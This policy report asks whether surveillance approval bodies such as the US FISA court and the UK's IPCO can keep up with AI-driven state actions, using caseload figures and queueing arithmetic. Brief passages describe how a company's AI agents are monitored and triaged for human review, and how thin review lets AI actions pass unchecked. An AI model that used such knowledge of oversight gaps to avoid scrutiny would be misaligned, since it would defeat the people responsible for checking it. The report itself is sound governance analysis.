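# Whether Human Approving Bodies Can Keep Pace with AI-Driven State Actions

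## What an approving body does, and how much it can review

Many legal systems forbid officials to use certain powers without someone else's consent. A detective usually needs a judge's signature to search a house, and an intelligence service may need the consent of a court or commission to read a suspect's messages. Lawyers call this prior approval. It comes before the act, whereas inspectors and trial courts review an act while it is happening or afterwards. The approving body is the court, commission or official whose consent the law requires.

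A second lock is a stricter arrangement, in which the executive first authorises the act itself and an independent person or body must then agree. The United Kingdom calls its version the double lock. An agency that wants to use one of the most intrusive surveillance powers applies to a minister, whose officials often ask the agency whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the minister signs, the papers go to a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who works with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). According to IPCO, the warrant can be issued only if the judge approves it. In emergencies, such as an immediate threat to life, the warrant takes effect at once and the judge approves or quashes it afterwards. Rules that let an action start first and require approval within a fixed time are called urgent procedures.

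Without the second lock, one office would decide both whether an act is useful and whether the law allows it. The second lock also gives the judges a view of the whole system. IPCO's *Annual Report 2018* describes judges asking the office's inspectors to look into particular issues on their visits, and inspectors reporting back what they learn.

These approval processes developed around human applicants. Someone had to find the suspect, gather the grounds and write the request, and that work limited the number of requests. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the general point that the friction of a large bureaucracy has historically limited what governments can do, and that AI could remove it. An approving body would then face far more requests, arriving far faster, with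 no more time to review them.

### How many AI-driven state actions there are

In this report, an AI-driven state action is an act against a person or a computer system that an AI system selects, recommends or carries out. Examples include a police stop of someone whose face a program picked out of a crowd and an attack on a military target that a program proposed. The definition excludes routine office uses, such as a chatbot drafting a civil servant's emails. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, describes a more extensive use of AI, in which agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little human direction) apply for a search warrant, collect the digital evidence, perhaps by hacking the suspect's devices, and pass it to other agents that prepare the prosecution.

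No public count of AI-driven state actions appears to exist. The nearest official figure comes from the United States, where federal agencies must report how they use AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, collects these reports. Its inventory of 14 April 2026 lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them.

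The growth of that figure is also uncertain. Government Executive and Global Government Forum compare it with 1,757 uses in 2024 and report a rise of 105%. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a rise of nearly 70%, which fits the 2,133 uses FedScoop reported for 2024. Part of the rise comes from fuller reporting, which NASA's spokeswoman gave as the reason the agency went from 18 uses to 425.

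The gaps in the inventory matter more here than its growth. It leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and non-public national security uses, as FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* notes. Many of the powers that need prior approval fall in these areas. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026), of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, says government secrecy keeps the uses of AI in surveillance, including against Americans, out of reach of people who sue over them. A US Senate bill from April 2026, *S. 4402*, would require a report on AI and access to raw foreign intelligence intercepts but would not create an approval step.

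The inventory also counts uses rather than individual acts, so a system that flags people for investigation is one use whether it flags ten of them or a million. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) shows how large the number of acts can be. The agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes processes 4 to 5 million claims a day, runs about 250 AI models daily to find suspicious billing, and has roughly 500 fraud investigators. If the investigators tried to read every claim, each would have 8,000 to 10,000 to read a day, which leaves about three seconds for each in an eight-hour shift.

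The best figures on AI agents come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, as both Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* report. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need over 8 million hours. These were ordinary software tasks that nobody would want a judge to review, and the numbers are the company's own, but they show the scale at which one organisation can already run agents.

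### Who has proposed independent approval, and why

The most detailed proposal for government AI is O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). It would have the US Congress ban AI by default in a list of "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, domestic military deployments and prosecutions. To lift the ban for one system, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, permitted users and test results, and Congress would vote on a bill. Narrow AI systems, and testing and development, would have standing permission.

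He gives three reasons. First, soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, and they fear prosecution, but an AI system could be built to obey without either restraint. Second, the harm one bad official can do is limited, but one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department, so its design deserves the scrutiny the Senate gives a department head. Third, Congress cannot write rules in advance for every design choice, though it can judge a finished system.

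O'Keefe raises the objection that a gridlocked Congress is a poor judge of complex technology, and in response proposes a new expert office that Congress alone would control. The office would help with expertise but do little about gridlock. Judges' workload is a further difficulty. In O'Keefe's own example, an AI system combines government and purchased data, finds thousands of undetected crimes and obtains warrants to investigate them. Congress would approve that system once, but judges would still review the warrants case by case, and there would be thousands more of them.

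Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, to make it harder to deploy them against domestic opponents. However, those people could all belong to the same chain of command, in which case the rule would not provide an independent check. Forethought also suggests having software report suspicious behaviour by government AI to bodies such as the US surveillance court or congressional committees.

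In Britain the debate concerns police technology. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, covered facial recognition and similar tools. One of its questions, as techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* summarises it, was whether some uses should need approval from a senior officer or from an independent body. Three responses favoured independence:

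- PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026), from a research project on AI in policing, would have an independent regulator authorise high-risk uses in advance and would let police use only technology that has already passed certification.
- Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, from the civil liberties organisation, asks for independent authorisation on the model of the EU's AI Act, and cites racial bias in police systems and the presence of children on watchlists.
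- Gikay (2026), in a response from Brunel University, would keep the police's internal approval and add an independent one for specified deployments.

None of these proposals turns on how many requests the approving body could handle.

### The arithmetic of review

The basic limit is simple:

decisions per year = reviewers × hours per reviewer ÷ review time

Review time is the working time a reviewer spends on one request. A hypothetical body with 10 reviewers, each of whom has 1,000 hours a year to read requests, can decide 10 × 1,000 ÷ 0.5 = 20,000 requests a year at 30 minutes each. If it must answer 200,000 requests a year, the average review time falls to 3 minutes. With 2 million requests, it falls to 18 seconds.

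Trouble starts before the body reaches 20,000, because requests do not arrive evenly. A reviewer with nothing to do on Monday cannot save the hour for Thursday, when six requests come in together. Spare time is what clears such a cluster, and the busier the body, the less of it there is. For a single reviewer, the standard result in queueing theory is that the average wait before a case is opened equals

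review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of working time that the requests fill. The formula assumes that requests come at random moments and vary a good deal in length. As u approaches 1 the divisor approaches zero and the wait shoots up. Ten reviewers who share one queue do much better than ten with separate queues, since whoever is free takes the next case, but the curve bends in the same way. For the invented body:

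| Requests a year | Share of capacity | Average wait, shared queue | Average wait, separate queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 80% | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| 18,000 | 90% | 20 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 19,000 | 95% | 50 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 19,800 | 99% | almost 5 hours | 49.5 hours |

The waits are in working hours. In the shared queue, raising requests by about a quarter, from 16,000 to 19,800, makes the average wait nearly fifty times as long. Above 20,000, the backlog keeps growing and the wait never stabilizes. If 200,000 requests came in each year and the reviewers still spent 30 minutes on each, the body would leave 180,000 undecided each year, which is nine years' work. A body that has to answer quickly must therefore run well below capacity, and one that is idle part of the time may be the right size.

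Software firms already face this problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. It connects this to Amdahl's Law, the rule that the slowest unimproved step limits how much a whole process can speed up.

### Six possible responses

When there are more requests than reviewers can handle, a government can hire more reviewers, spend less time on each case, make each approval cover more, choose which cases get attention, review later, or cap the number of actions, and real systems combine these options.

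Adding reviewers is the only response that changes neither the review nor the number of actions. The invented body would need 100 reviewers for 200,000 requests and 1,000 for 2 million. Where the law requires judges, few are available (the US surveillance court has eleven). Money is also short. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that his department no longer has the resources to keep a person checking AI tasks. He would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges, a strong risk framework and continuous network monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the US border agency, argued for keeping humans in the loop. Neither was talking about warrants, but approving bodies face the same staffing problem.

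Cutting the time spent on each case requires no extra money and does not appear in a budget. If review time falls far enough, approval becomes a formality that officials still carry out but that could not realistically change the outcome. Haste also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

One approval can cover a person, a group, a deployment or a whole programme instead of a single act. If each approval covered 100 acts, the hypothetical body could deal with 2 million acts a year and still spend 30 minutes on each approval. O'Keefe's plan goes furthest, with one vote for each system. The reviewer then judges a design and a set of rules and may never see what happens to any particular person, so a mistake in the approved system is repeated in every act.

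Selection can mean triage, which sorts requests so that some get full review and others little or none, or sampling, in which reviewers read a random selection of cases and draw conclusions about the rest. In triage, whoever builds the filter decides which cases humans see. The Medicare and Medicaid agency uses models to pick the riskiest claims for investigators. Anthropic uses triage on a larger scale. Mint reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 a week reach a human.

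In later review, the body examines an action after it has happened. This suits actions that can be undone. Forethought thinks AI could make later review easier, because AI systems create records automatically and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour, although the speed of AI systems makes human oversight harder. O'Keefe argues for approval in advance partly because the remedies available afterwards for abuses such as selective prosecution are limited.

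A cap limits the number of actions to what the approving body can review. In the example, the body can keep up with a cap of 20,000 actions at 30 minutes a case, although the waits in the table mean that a prudent government would set the cap lower. O'Keefe suggests a similar cap on the scale of deployments, which Congress could raise as its confidence grew. A cap also makes the state forgo lawful and useful actions, and Forethought worries that rules that slow adoption could weaken democracies against foreign competitors.

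### Four tests of meaningful review

Any of these responses can preserve the signature and lose the review. Four tests help to tell whether that has happened.

A reviewer who reads about 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes just to read a 5,000-word application. The same reviewer can read 750 words in three minutes and 75 words in 18 seconds.

The reviewer also needs to see the evidence itself, including any against the application, rather than just the applicant's summary. For an AI-driven action, the reviewer should see why the system chose this person and how often such choices turn out wrong.

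An approving body also needs the power to refuse. Its refusal must stop the act or, under an urgent procedure, undo it, and reviewers must be able to refuse without suffering for it.

Last, there should be evidence that review changes outcomes. The natural measure is the intervention rate, the share of requests that are refused, returned, narrowed, withdrawn or otherwise changed because of review. Refusals alone are a poor substitute. One of IPCO's annual reports gives the example of an agency withdrawing an application after a judge's query, which it treats as showing the value of judicial oversight even though the statistics record no refusal. IPCO also encourages agencies to brief the judges early on novel or contentious cases, so that the formal application can address their concerns. A body that receives 1,000 requests, refuses 2, sends back 80 for changes and sees 30 withdrawn after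 questions has a refusal rate of 0.2% and an intervention rate of 11.2%.

Applicants who expect a careful reader may also prepare better, or drop a weak request before anyone outside the agency sees it, and neither rate captures that effect. But a body that approved requests with little scrutiny would also report few refusals. Machine review is similarly hard to judge. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one agent decision in 47,000 in August 2026, which could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was lax. To tell a good reviewer from a lax one, an outsider needs the first drafts, the judges' questions and the withdrawn requests as well as the refusals.

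## The United States surveillance court: eleven judges and a few hundred applications

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves spying inside the United States. Congress created it in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which generally requires the government to get a judge's order before it taps phones or searches property in the country for foreign intelligence. The Chief Justice picks the court's eleven judges from the federal district courts, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). For an individual order, the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses or is about to use the phone line, account or building in question. Senior executive officials must sign the application before the judge rules on it, so the court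 is a second check. Only the government appears before the judge, as in an ordinary application for a search warrant.

### From draft application to order

Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, explained the procedure in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. One of the eleven judges is on duty in Washington each week and handles most submissions. The government must send a proposed application, a near-final draft without the officials' signatures, at least seven days before it wants a ruling.

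A staff lawyer at the court checks the draft application against the statute and often phones the Justice Department to ask for missing facts. The lawyer then writes the judge an analysis that lists the application's weak points and may recommend more evidence, a shorter period of surveillance or special reports to the court. The judge reads both documents and decides preliminarily whether to approve the application, add conditions, ask for more facts or hold a hearing.

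The staff lawyer passes this view to the government, which can add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file a final version unchanged or drop the request. At a hearing, the judge can question the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency that wants the order. Even after the final filing, the judge can shorten the order's duration, redraft it or add reporting requirements. A judge who refuses must give written reasons. The court keeps the staff analysis and the judge's notes, so a judge who receives a renewal request can see the previous judge's concerns.

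The seven-day notice does not apply in emergencies. FISA lets the Attorney General authorise surveillance at once, provided that a judge of the court is told at the time and receives an application within seven days. If the judge refuses the application, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally may not use what it collected. The Justice Department's yearly letter to Congress has no separate figure for emergencies, so it does not show how often surveillance began before a judge saw an application.

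### Two counts of the same review

The Department of Justice (2026) gives two sets of figures for 2025, one of which comes from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts and counts proposed applications. By that count, the court received 257 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. It granted 157 orders as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 applications in part and denied 3 in full. The court therefore modified or denied, at least in part, 100 of the 257 (39%), and it denied 1.2% in full.

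The department counts only final applications. There were 254, of which 250 included requests for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250, eight of them (3.2%) with modifications.

Suppose the government asks to monitor three email accounts and the judge finds grounds for only two. The government's lawyers delete the third account and file a final version, which the judge signs. The courts record that the judge cut the request, while the department records an approval without changes. The government also sometimes drops an application after learning that the judge would refuse it. The courts' figures include these cases, even though the government never files a final application. Walton complained in 2013 that journalists used the department's numbers to suggest that the court approved more than 99% of applications. Since 2015 the law has required a separate public report, the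 Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, with the numbers of applications submitted, granted, modified and denied.

The 39% figure should be read with caution. It counts an order shortened by a month the same as one that loses half of what was requested. Government lawyers may also ask for more than they need because they expect the court to cut it. Walton found that 24.4% of matters in the third quarter of 2013 ended with substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions, though he warned that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court had caused it, could be a judgment call. His figure covered only three months and included all kinds of matter, so the higher 39% does not show that the court has become stricter since. Still, both figures are far from what the final filings suggest. The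 court also looks less lenient beside ordinary criminal courts, which rejected only five of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012.

There appears to be no official figure for review time, but the caseload sets an upper limit. The 257 applications average about five a week, so a duty judge working 40 hours could spend at most eight hours on each. In practice the judge has less time, because the court also receives other filings and reports of breaches. A staff lawyer also works on each application. Together they have ample time to read an application closely and question the people who wrote it.

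### Section 702: yearly approval of a programme

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the compelled help of communications companies. Instead of approving individual targets, the judges review two sets of rules and a written certification from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence that the collection meets the law's requirements. The targeting procedures set out how analysts establish that a person is a foreigner outside the United States whose messages have intelligence value. The minimisation procedures limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans whose messages they collect incidentally.

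The court spends longer on these papers than on an individual application. According to Walton, the government usually sends a draft about a month before the final filing, and several staff lawyers review it. The judge then has 30 days by law to decide whether the certification is complete and whether the procedures comply with the statute and the Constitution. If they fall short, the government must correct them within 30 days or stop the collection.

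ODNI (2026) reports that the court issued three Section 702 orders in 2025. On 20 February it refused a new certification for collecting intelligence on the drug trade. On 18 March it renewed the existing certifications, and on 9 April it approved the drug certification. ODNI also reports that the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 that year, up 20% from 291,824 in 2024. That is about 117,000 targets per order, or 175,000 for each of the two that granted approval.

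The Department of Justice counted between 500 and 999 people as targets of individual electronic surveillance orders in 2025, or two to four for each approved application. One Section 702 order covers tens of thousands of times as many targets as one individual order. The comparison is rough, because one person's surveillance may need several renewals in a year, and a Section 702 target can be a group or a foreign government.

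Review at this level can catch a bad rule before it affects anyone. The February refusal held up a whole category of collection for seven weeks, which refusing an individual application could not do. But the judge cannot catch an analyst who picks the wrong person under a sound rule. Agency staff must apply the targeting procedures to every target, and no one outside the executive has to approve their choices beforehand.

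### National security letters: records without a judge

The FBI can demand some kinds of records with a national security letter, which needs no judge's prior approval. The laws behind these letters cover records from banks, credit agencies and telephone and internet companies, such as account details and billing records. They do not cover the content of calls or messages. The FBI made 29,203 such requests in 2025, by adding up the three figures that the Department of Justice reports:

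- 7,519 requests about Americans and permanent residents
- 14,004 requests about other people
- 7,680 requests only for subscriber details, such as the name behind an account

These requests concerned roughly 7,500 people, though the department notes that the FBI may count someone twice if their name is spelled two ways. There were 114 requests for every application to the court. No outside body reviews the requests in advance, so they have no intervention rate.

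| Route | Number in 2025 | Who approves beforehand | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual court orders | 257 proposed applications | A judge | Two to four people on average |
| Section 702 | 349,823 targets | A judge, but only for the certification and procedures | About 117,000 targets per order |
| National security letters | 29,203 requests | The FBI | One request for records |

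Volume does not fully explain this pattern, because Congress had other reasons to require less review. Foreigners abroad have weaker protection under the US Constitution than people inside the country, and phone records reveal less than the calls themselves. The numbers may also be high partly because review is light. An agency that had to prove probable cause to a judge for each foreign target would drop many of them, and some would not meet the standard, since a foreigner can have useful information without being anyone's agent. The figures do show that the court has only ever had to review a small number of individual cases closely.

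### How the court learns about breaches

The judges rely on the government both for the facts in an application and for reports of whether officials obey the orders. Under the court's rules, the government must notify the judge in writing as soon as it discovers that someone has broken an order, or broken the law while carrying it out. The notice must explain what happened, what the government will change and what it will do with any information it should not have. Staff lawyers read the notices and alert the judge to the serious ones. Walton explained that the judge can then ask questions, hold a hearing or order the government to stop.

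The process starts only when the government notices its own mistake, so a breach that an agency misses or conceals may never reach the court. In a statement to the *Washington Post* in August 2013, Walton said that the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government told it and could not investigate non-compliance itself, and that other courts were in the same position.

The surveillance court is only partly comparable to other courts. When police obtain a search warrant with false statements, the defendant's lawyer may expose the falsehoods at trial, but most targets of foreign intelligence surveillance never learn of it. According to ODNI, the government gave notice in only two criminal proceedings in 2024 and six in 2025 that it intended to use certain information from FISA surveillance.

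Congress has added safeguards since Walton wrote his letters, when FISA gave the court no way to invite outsiders' views. A 2015 law provided for independent experts, called amici curiae, who can argue for privacy or explain the technology. A 2024 law lets the court appoint more than one in a case and requires it to have lawyers check individual surveillance applications under set guidelines. Extension requests for surveillance of an American must now generally go back to the same judge. Each application must be certified as accurate and complete, and must include any information known to the applicant that might clear the target. Officials who deliberately mislead the court face mandatory discipline, and the Justice Department must audit the FBI's searches for Americans in the Section 702 data.

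These changes make it riskier to mislead the judges and give them better help in spotting gaps, but the court still has no investigators of its own. ODNI lists three ways the court checks compliance: mandatory reports on each identified incident, special reporting requirements and hearings. All of them depend on what the government discloses. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), a commentary that favours a warrant requirement, goes further, arguing that nobody can independently verify the programme's compliance record. The court's reliance on government disclosure matters most under Section 702, because the judge approves the rules without seeing how analysts apply them and learns of errors in individual choices mainly from the government's reports.

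### The 2026 lapse and the demand for warrants

Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June 2026, the day after the House of Representatives voted down another extension by 198 to 218. The lapse covered the whole of Title VII of FISA, which also contains powers to target Americans abroad. It did not affect the emergency procedure or individual orders for surveillance inside the country, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

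Collection under Section 702 continued despite the lapse. The law allows it until the court's latest yearly approval expires, and companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's public radio report *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Sledge (2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027 in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* A single court approval has kept a programme with hundreds of thousands of targets running for months after its statute expired.

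As of 20 November 2026, Congress had not renewed the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes over. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want major reforms first. Their best-known demand is that officials get a warrant before reading Americans' messages in the Section 702 data.

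The dispute over requiring warrants is mainly about privacy and security, but it also raises the question of whether judges could handle the work. According to ODNI, the FBI searched Section 702 data using 7,413 terms connected with Americans in 2025, and three other intelligence agencies together used 7,724. If each FBI term needed a warrant, the surveillance court would receive 29 times as many warrant requests as it now receives individual applications. If the other agencies' terms needed warrants too, it would receive 59 times as many.

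The number of judges needed depends on how closely they read each request. If each judge worked 1,000 hours a year and spent half an hour on each request, the FBI's search terms would occupy between three and four full-time judges, and all the agencies' terms about eight. If judges spent a full working day on each request, the most the duty judge can now spend on an application, the FBI's terms alone would require 59 judges. The actual number could be much lower, since officials would have nothing to read when a search finds nothing, and Congress would probably exempt emergencies. A warrant rule for searches therefore looks feasible with a larger court if the judges read quickly or the exceptions are wide.

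If the court had to approve every foreign target individually, the 349,823 targets of 2025 would take 175 full-time judges at half an hour each. The present eleven judges, doing nothing else, would have less than two minutes for each target. Homeland Security News Wire argues that the government can take any truly urgent target to the court for an individual order. That may be right for a few dozen or even a few hundred targets, if the evidence is strong enough, but the agencies could not replace the programme at its present size this way.

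The procedure for individual applications could probably absorb some growth. If software helped the agencies prepare ten times as many applications, about 49 would arrive each week, and a single duty judge would have 49 minutes for each. With all eleven judges on duty, the time for each application would go back up to nearly nine hours, but the judges would have to leave the cases in their home courts. The staff lawyers might run out of time sooner, because they receive every draft before a judge does and ask many of the questions that lead the government to change its requests.

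## The United Kingdom: judges for warrants, officials for 329,000 data requests

The US surveillance court reviews a few hundred individual applications a year, while IPCO, the British office that runs the double lock, decides on thousands of warrants and hundreds of thousands of requests for phone and internet records. Its judicial commissioners decide on warrants for the most intrusive powers. Trained staff, called authorising individuals, decide on most requests for communications data, which covers the who, when, where and how of a call or message but not its content.

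The second group used to form a separate body, the Office for Communications Data Authorisations, which merged with IPCO on 1 March 2024. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) is the first since the merger. Its figures are no longer the newest, as IPCO published its report for 2025 on 29 October 2026, according to F-News' *Geheimdienst-Blamage*.

### What the commissioners review

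Two powers account for most of the warrants. Targeted interception lets an agency listen to a person's calls or read their messages. Targeted equipment interference lets it break into a device, for example by accessing a computer remotely or secretly downloading a phone's contents. For some police powers, a senior officer takes the minister's place in the double lock.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the commissioner to apply the principles that courts use in judicial review. The commissioner asks whether the minister could lawfully conclude that the action was necessary and proportionate. A commissioner who would have weighed the case differently may still have to approve a reasonable decision, so the legal test keeps refusals down. Before deciding, the commissioner can question the agency and consult IPCO's lawyers, its inspectors and its Technology Advisory Panel, a group of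 outside experts.

Some warrants need a minister's approval but not a commissioner's. In 2024 ministers issued 436 of these that let the intelligence agencies interfere with property or radio signals, and 92 that covered acts abroad.

The commissioners themselves had 7,215 matters to decide that year: 3,059 interception warrants, 3,036 equipment interference warrants, 515 authorisations for intrusive surveillance (such as a microphone hidden in a home or private car) and 605 others. Most of the others concern bulk collection, large personal datasets or requests to retain confidential correspondence with lawyers. IPCO's table has a higher total because it includes 658 authorisations for informants and undercover officers to take part in crime, about which the agencies only notify the commissioners.

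The commissioners refused 13 of these matters, or 0.18%. Eight were for equipment interference, three for keeping lawyers' material, one for interception and one for a bulk dataset. In 93 cases, commissioners asked someone outside the office for clarification. Most of those ended in approval after the agency supplied enough information or revised the application. If every request for clarification counts as an intervention and none of the 93 cases was among the 13 refusals, commissioners intervened in 1.5% of matters.

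That is much lower than the US court's 39%, but the two numbers measure different stages. The US figure counts drafts, while IPCO's count starts after a minister or senior officer has signed, so it leaves out any earlier changes the agencies made in response to officials' questions or early briefings with the judges.

Requests to keep lawyers' material, unlike interception warrants, reach a commissioner without a minister's decision first. Commissioners refused three of 144 such requests, or 2.1%, and one interception warrant in 3,059. The gap is consistent with ministers and their officials stopping many weak cases earlier, but three refusals are too few to prove this, and the legal questions differ.

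### Sixty-five minutes a case

In April 2024 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, ordered a review of how his office, IPCO, used its judges. A working group that included the chief executive and four judicial commissioners recommended fewer judges working fewer days. From October the office went from 15 commissioners working 90 days a year to 13 working 80, which cut the total by 23%, from 1,350 working days to 1,040. IPCO says the new arrangement saves money without reducing the service for authorisations.

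With 1,040 days, the 2024 caseload comes to about seven matters per commissioner per day, or at most 65 minutes per matter in a 7.5-hour day. The table extends this calculation to higher volumes, first for the 7,215 matters alone and then with the 3,265 additional reviews that the commissioners carry out under an agreement with the United States.

| Volume | Matters per commissioner per day | Longest average review time | The same, with additional reviews |
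|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 level | 7 | 65 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Ten times | 69 | 6.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| A hundred times | 694 | 39 seconds | 27 seconds |

These are upper limits that rest on several assumptions. The smaller staff worked only from October, so the days available in 2024 were closer to 1,270, or 79 minutes for each of the 7,215 matters. Those days must also cover support for inspections and, by IPCO's count, 102 renewals of long-running undercover deployments, none of which are included in the 7,215. A renewal on familiar facts may take a few minutes and a new bulk warrant several hours. The number of judges can also change, and IPCO's (2025) spring newsletter announced two new commissioners, due to start that May. If they were added to the 13, the limit would be 75 minutes.

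A commissioner now has 65 minutes for each application, enough to read 16,000 words at 250 words a minute, so there is time to read a substantial application and think about it. At ten times the volume, the review time would fall to 6.5 minutes, enough to read about 1,600 words with no time left to ask a question. To keep the present review time at that volume, the office would need 130 commissioners. Each must hold or have held high judicial office, which limits the number of eligible people.

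Ministers would run short of time too. If an AI system prepared ten times as many interception requests, the few ministers who can sign them would have about 120 to consider each working day instead of 12. Hurried ministers would pass more weak cases to the judges, who would also have less time to find them.

From 2014 to 2024, the number of interception warrants stayed between 2,795 and 4,574 a year, and IPCO describes warrant applications as relatively consistent since 2022. So far, the double lock has only had to handle a volume of warrants that changes little from year to year.

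### When the warrant comes first

In 2024, 264 (9%) of the 3,058 interception warrants that the commissioners approved were urgent, as were 565 (19%) of the 3,028 equipment interference warrants. Across both kinds, about one in seven was urgent.

The Act gives the commissioner until the end of the third working day after an urgent warrant is issued to approve or refuse it. After a refusal, the agency must stop the activity, and the commissioner may order it to destroy what it collected. By then, officers may already have read the contents of the phone. The published figures do not show how many of the 13 refusals were urgent cases, or therefore how often a judge stopped an operation that was already running.

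The urgent procedure lets agencies act before a judge has approved the warrant, but the judge must still review it in full by a fixed deadline. If a hundred urgent warrants were issued on one day, a hundred decisions would be due by the same evening later that week. If AI systems found leads that went stale within hours, agencies would have good reason to call far more of their requests urgent, and judges would increasingly rule on actions already taken.

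### One warrant for many people

A thematic warrant covers more than one subject. If the warrant names or describes everyone it covers, adding a person is what the law calls a major modification, and the agency must notify a commissioner. When a law enforcement agency wants to add someone to an equipment interference warrant, a commissioner must approve the change, and must do so in advance unless it is urgent.

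Other thematic warrants contain only a general description, such as the members of a particular smuggling network, because the agency cannot reasonably name every subject. The agency can then act against anyone who fits the description without asking for a modification, and its own staff add each phone number or email address.

A single approval can cover a whole communications platform. In 2020 the National Crime Agency obtained an equipment interference warrant to get into EncroChat, an encrypted messaging service. Users later argued, among other things, that the warrant did not relate to a "single investigation", which the law required. The tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance ruled against them, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. It held that the tribunal could accept the agency's evidence that people used EncroChat almost exclusively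 for crime.

AI would work well with warrants that describe their targets in general terms. The agency could write the description, the commissioner could approve it, and software could then search for everyone who matched. The number of targets could grow a hundredfold without requiring another warrant. The commissioner would have had plenty of time to review the application but would not have reviewed any of the targets individually.

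Britain has a partial answer to this. Under the UK-US Data Access Agreement, British agencies can request data from American communications companies. When an agency first targets a person under a general description and wants data through the agreement, it must explain in writing why the targeting is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner checks the explanation. IPCO calls this an additional review. The commissioners carried out 3,265 of these reviews in 2024, including some for communications data requests. That is more than the number of interception warrants they reviewed, though the additional reviews cover only requests made through the agreement. Checking each person agencies target under general descriptions would presumably be a much larger job.

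The additional reviews also changed what judges see in later cases, which the refusal figures do not show. An American company may hold years of a person's messages, whereas an ordinary British interception warrant covers future messages for up to six months. IPCO told MI5, the domestic security service, that it was giving this difference too little thought. MI5 offered to have its investigators record the period they wanted messages from in its internal systems, where inspectors could check it later. IPCO instead used its legal powers to make every authority include the period in the statement that the commissioner reads. MI5 began to apply the rule towards the end of 2024.

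In 2023 IPCO reviewed how agencies use thematic warrants, because different readings of the legal categories had led to inconsistent practice. It discussed the findings with the Home Office and the agencies in 2024 and was still waiting for the Home Office's view when it finished its report.

Bulk warrants pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. They let the intelligence agencies collect data on many people and then search it for approved "operational purposes", which the Prime Minister reviews each year. IPCO reports that the agencies rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of bulk warrants and have never applied to modify one. If every warrant lists every purpose, the list does little to limit what an analyst may search for. IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the purposes for bulk interception could be more specific.

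### Inspectors behind the judges

Unlike the US court, IPCO can carry out its own inspections. It made 393 in 2024, including 157 of police and other law enforcement agencies and 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Authorities report most errors themselves, but inspectors find others.

The Commissioner can also compel disclosure. In late 2023, inspectors at the Foreign Office asked for documents that officials had cited in applications for certain acts abroad. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024 and offered a summary of his conclusions. According to IPCO, no public authority had ever denied the Commissioner a document before. Leveson used his legal powers to formally request the papers from a new Foreign Secretary, and received them in September. The inspectors had established that the summary was insufficient. A judge who read only the application could not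 easily have found out what it left out.

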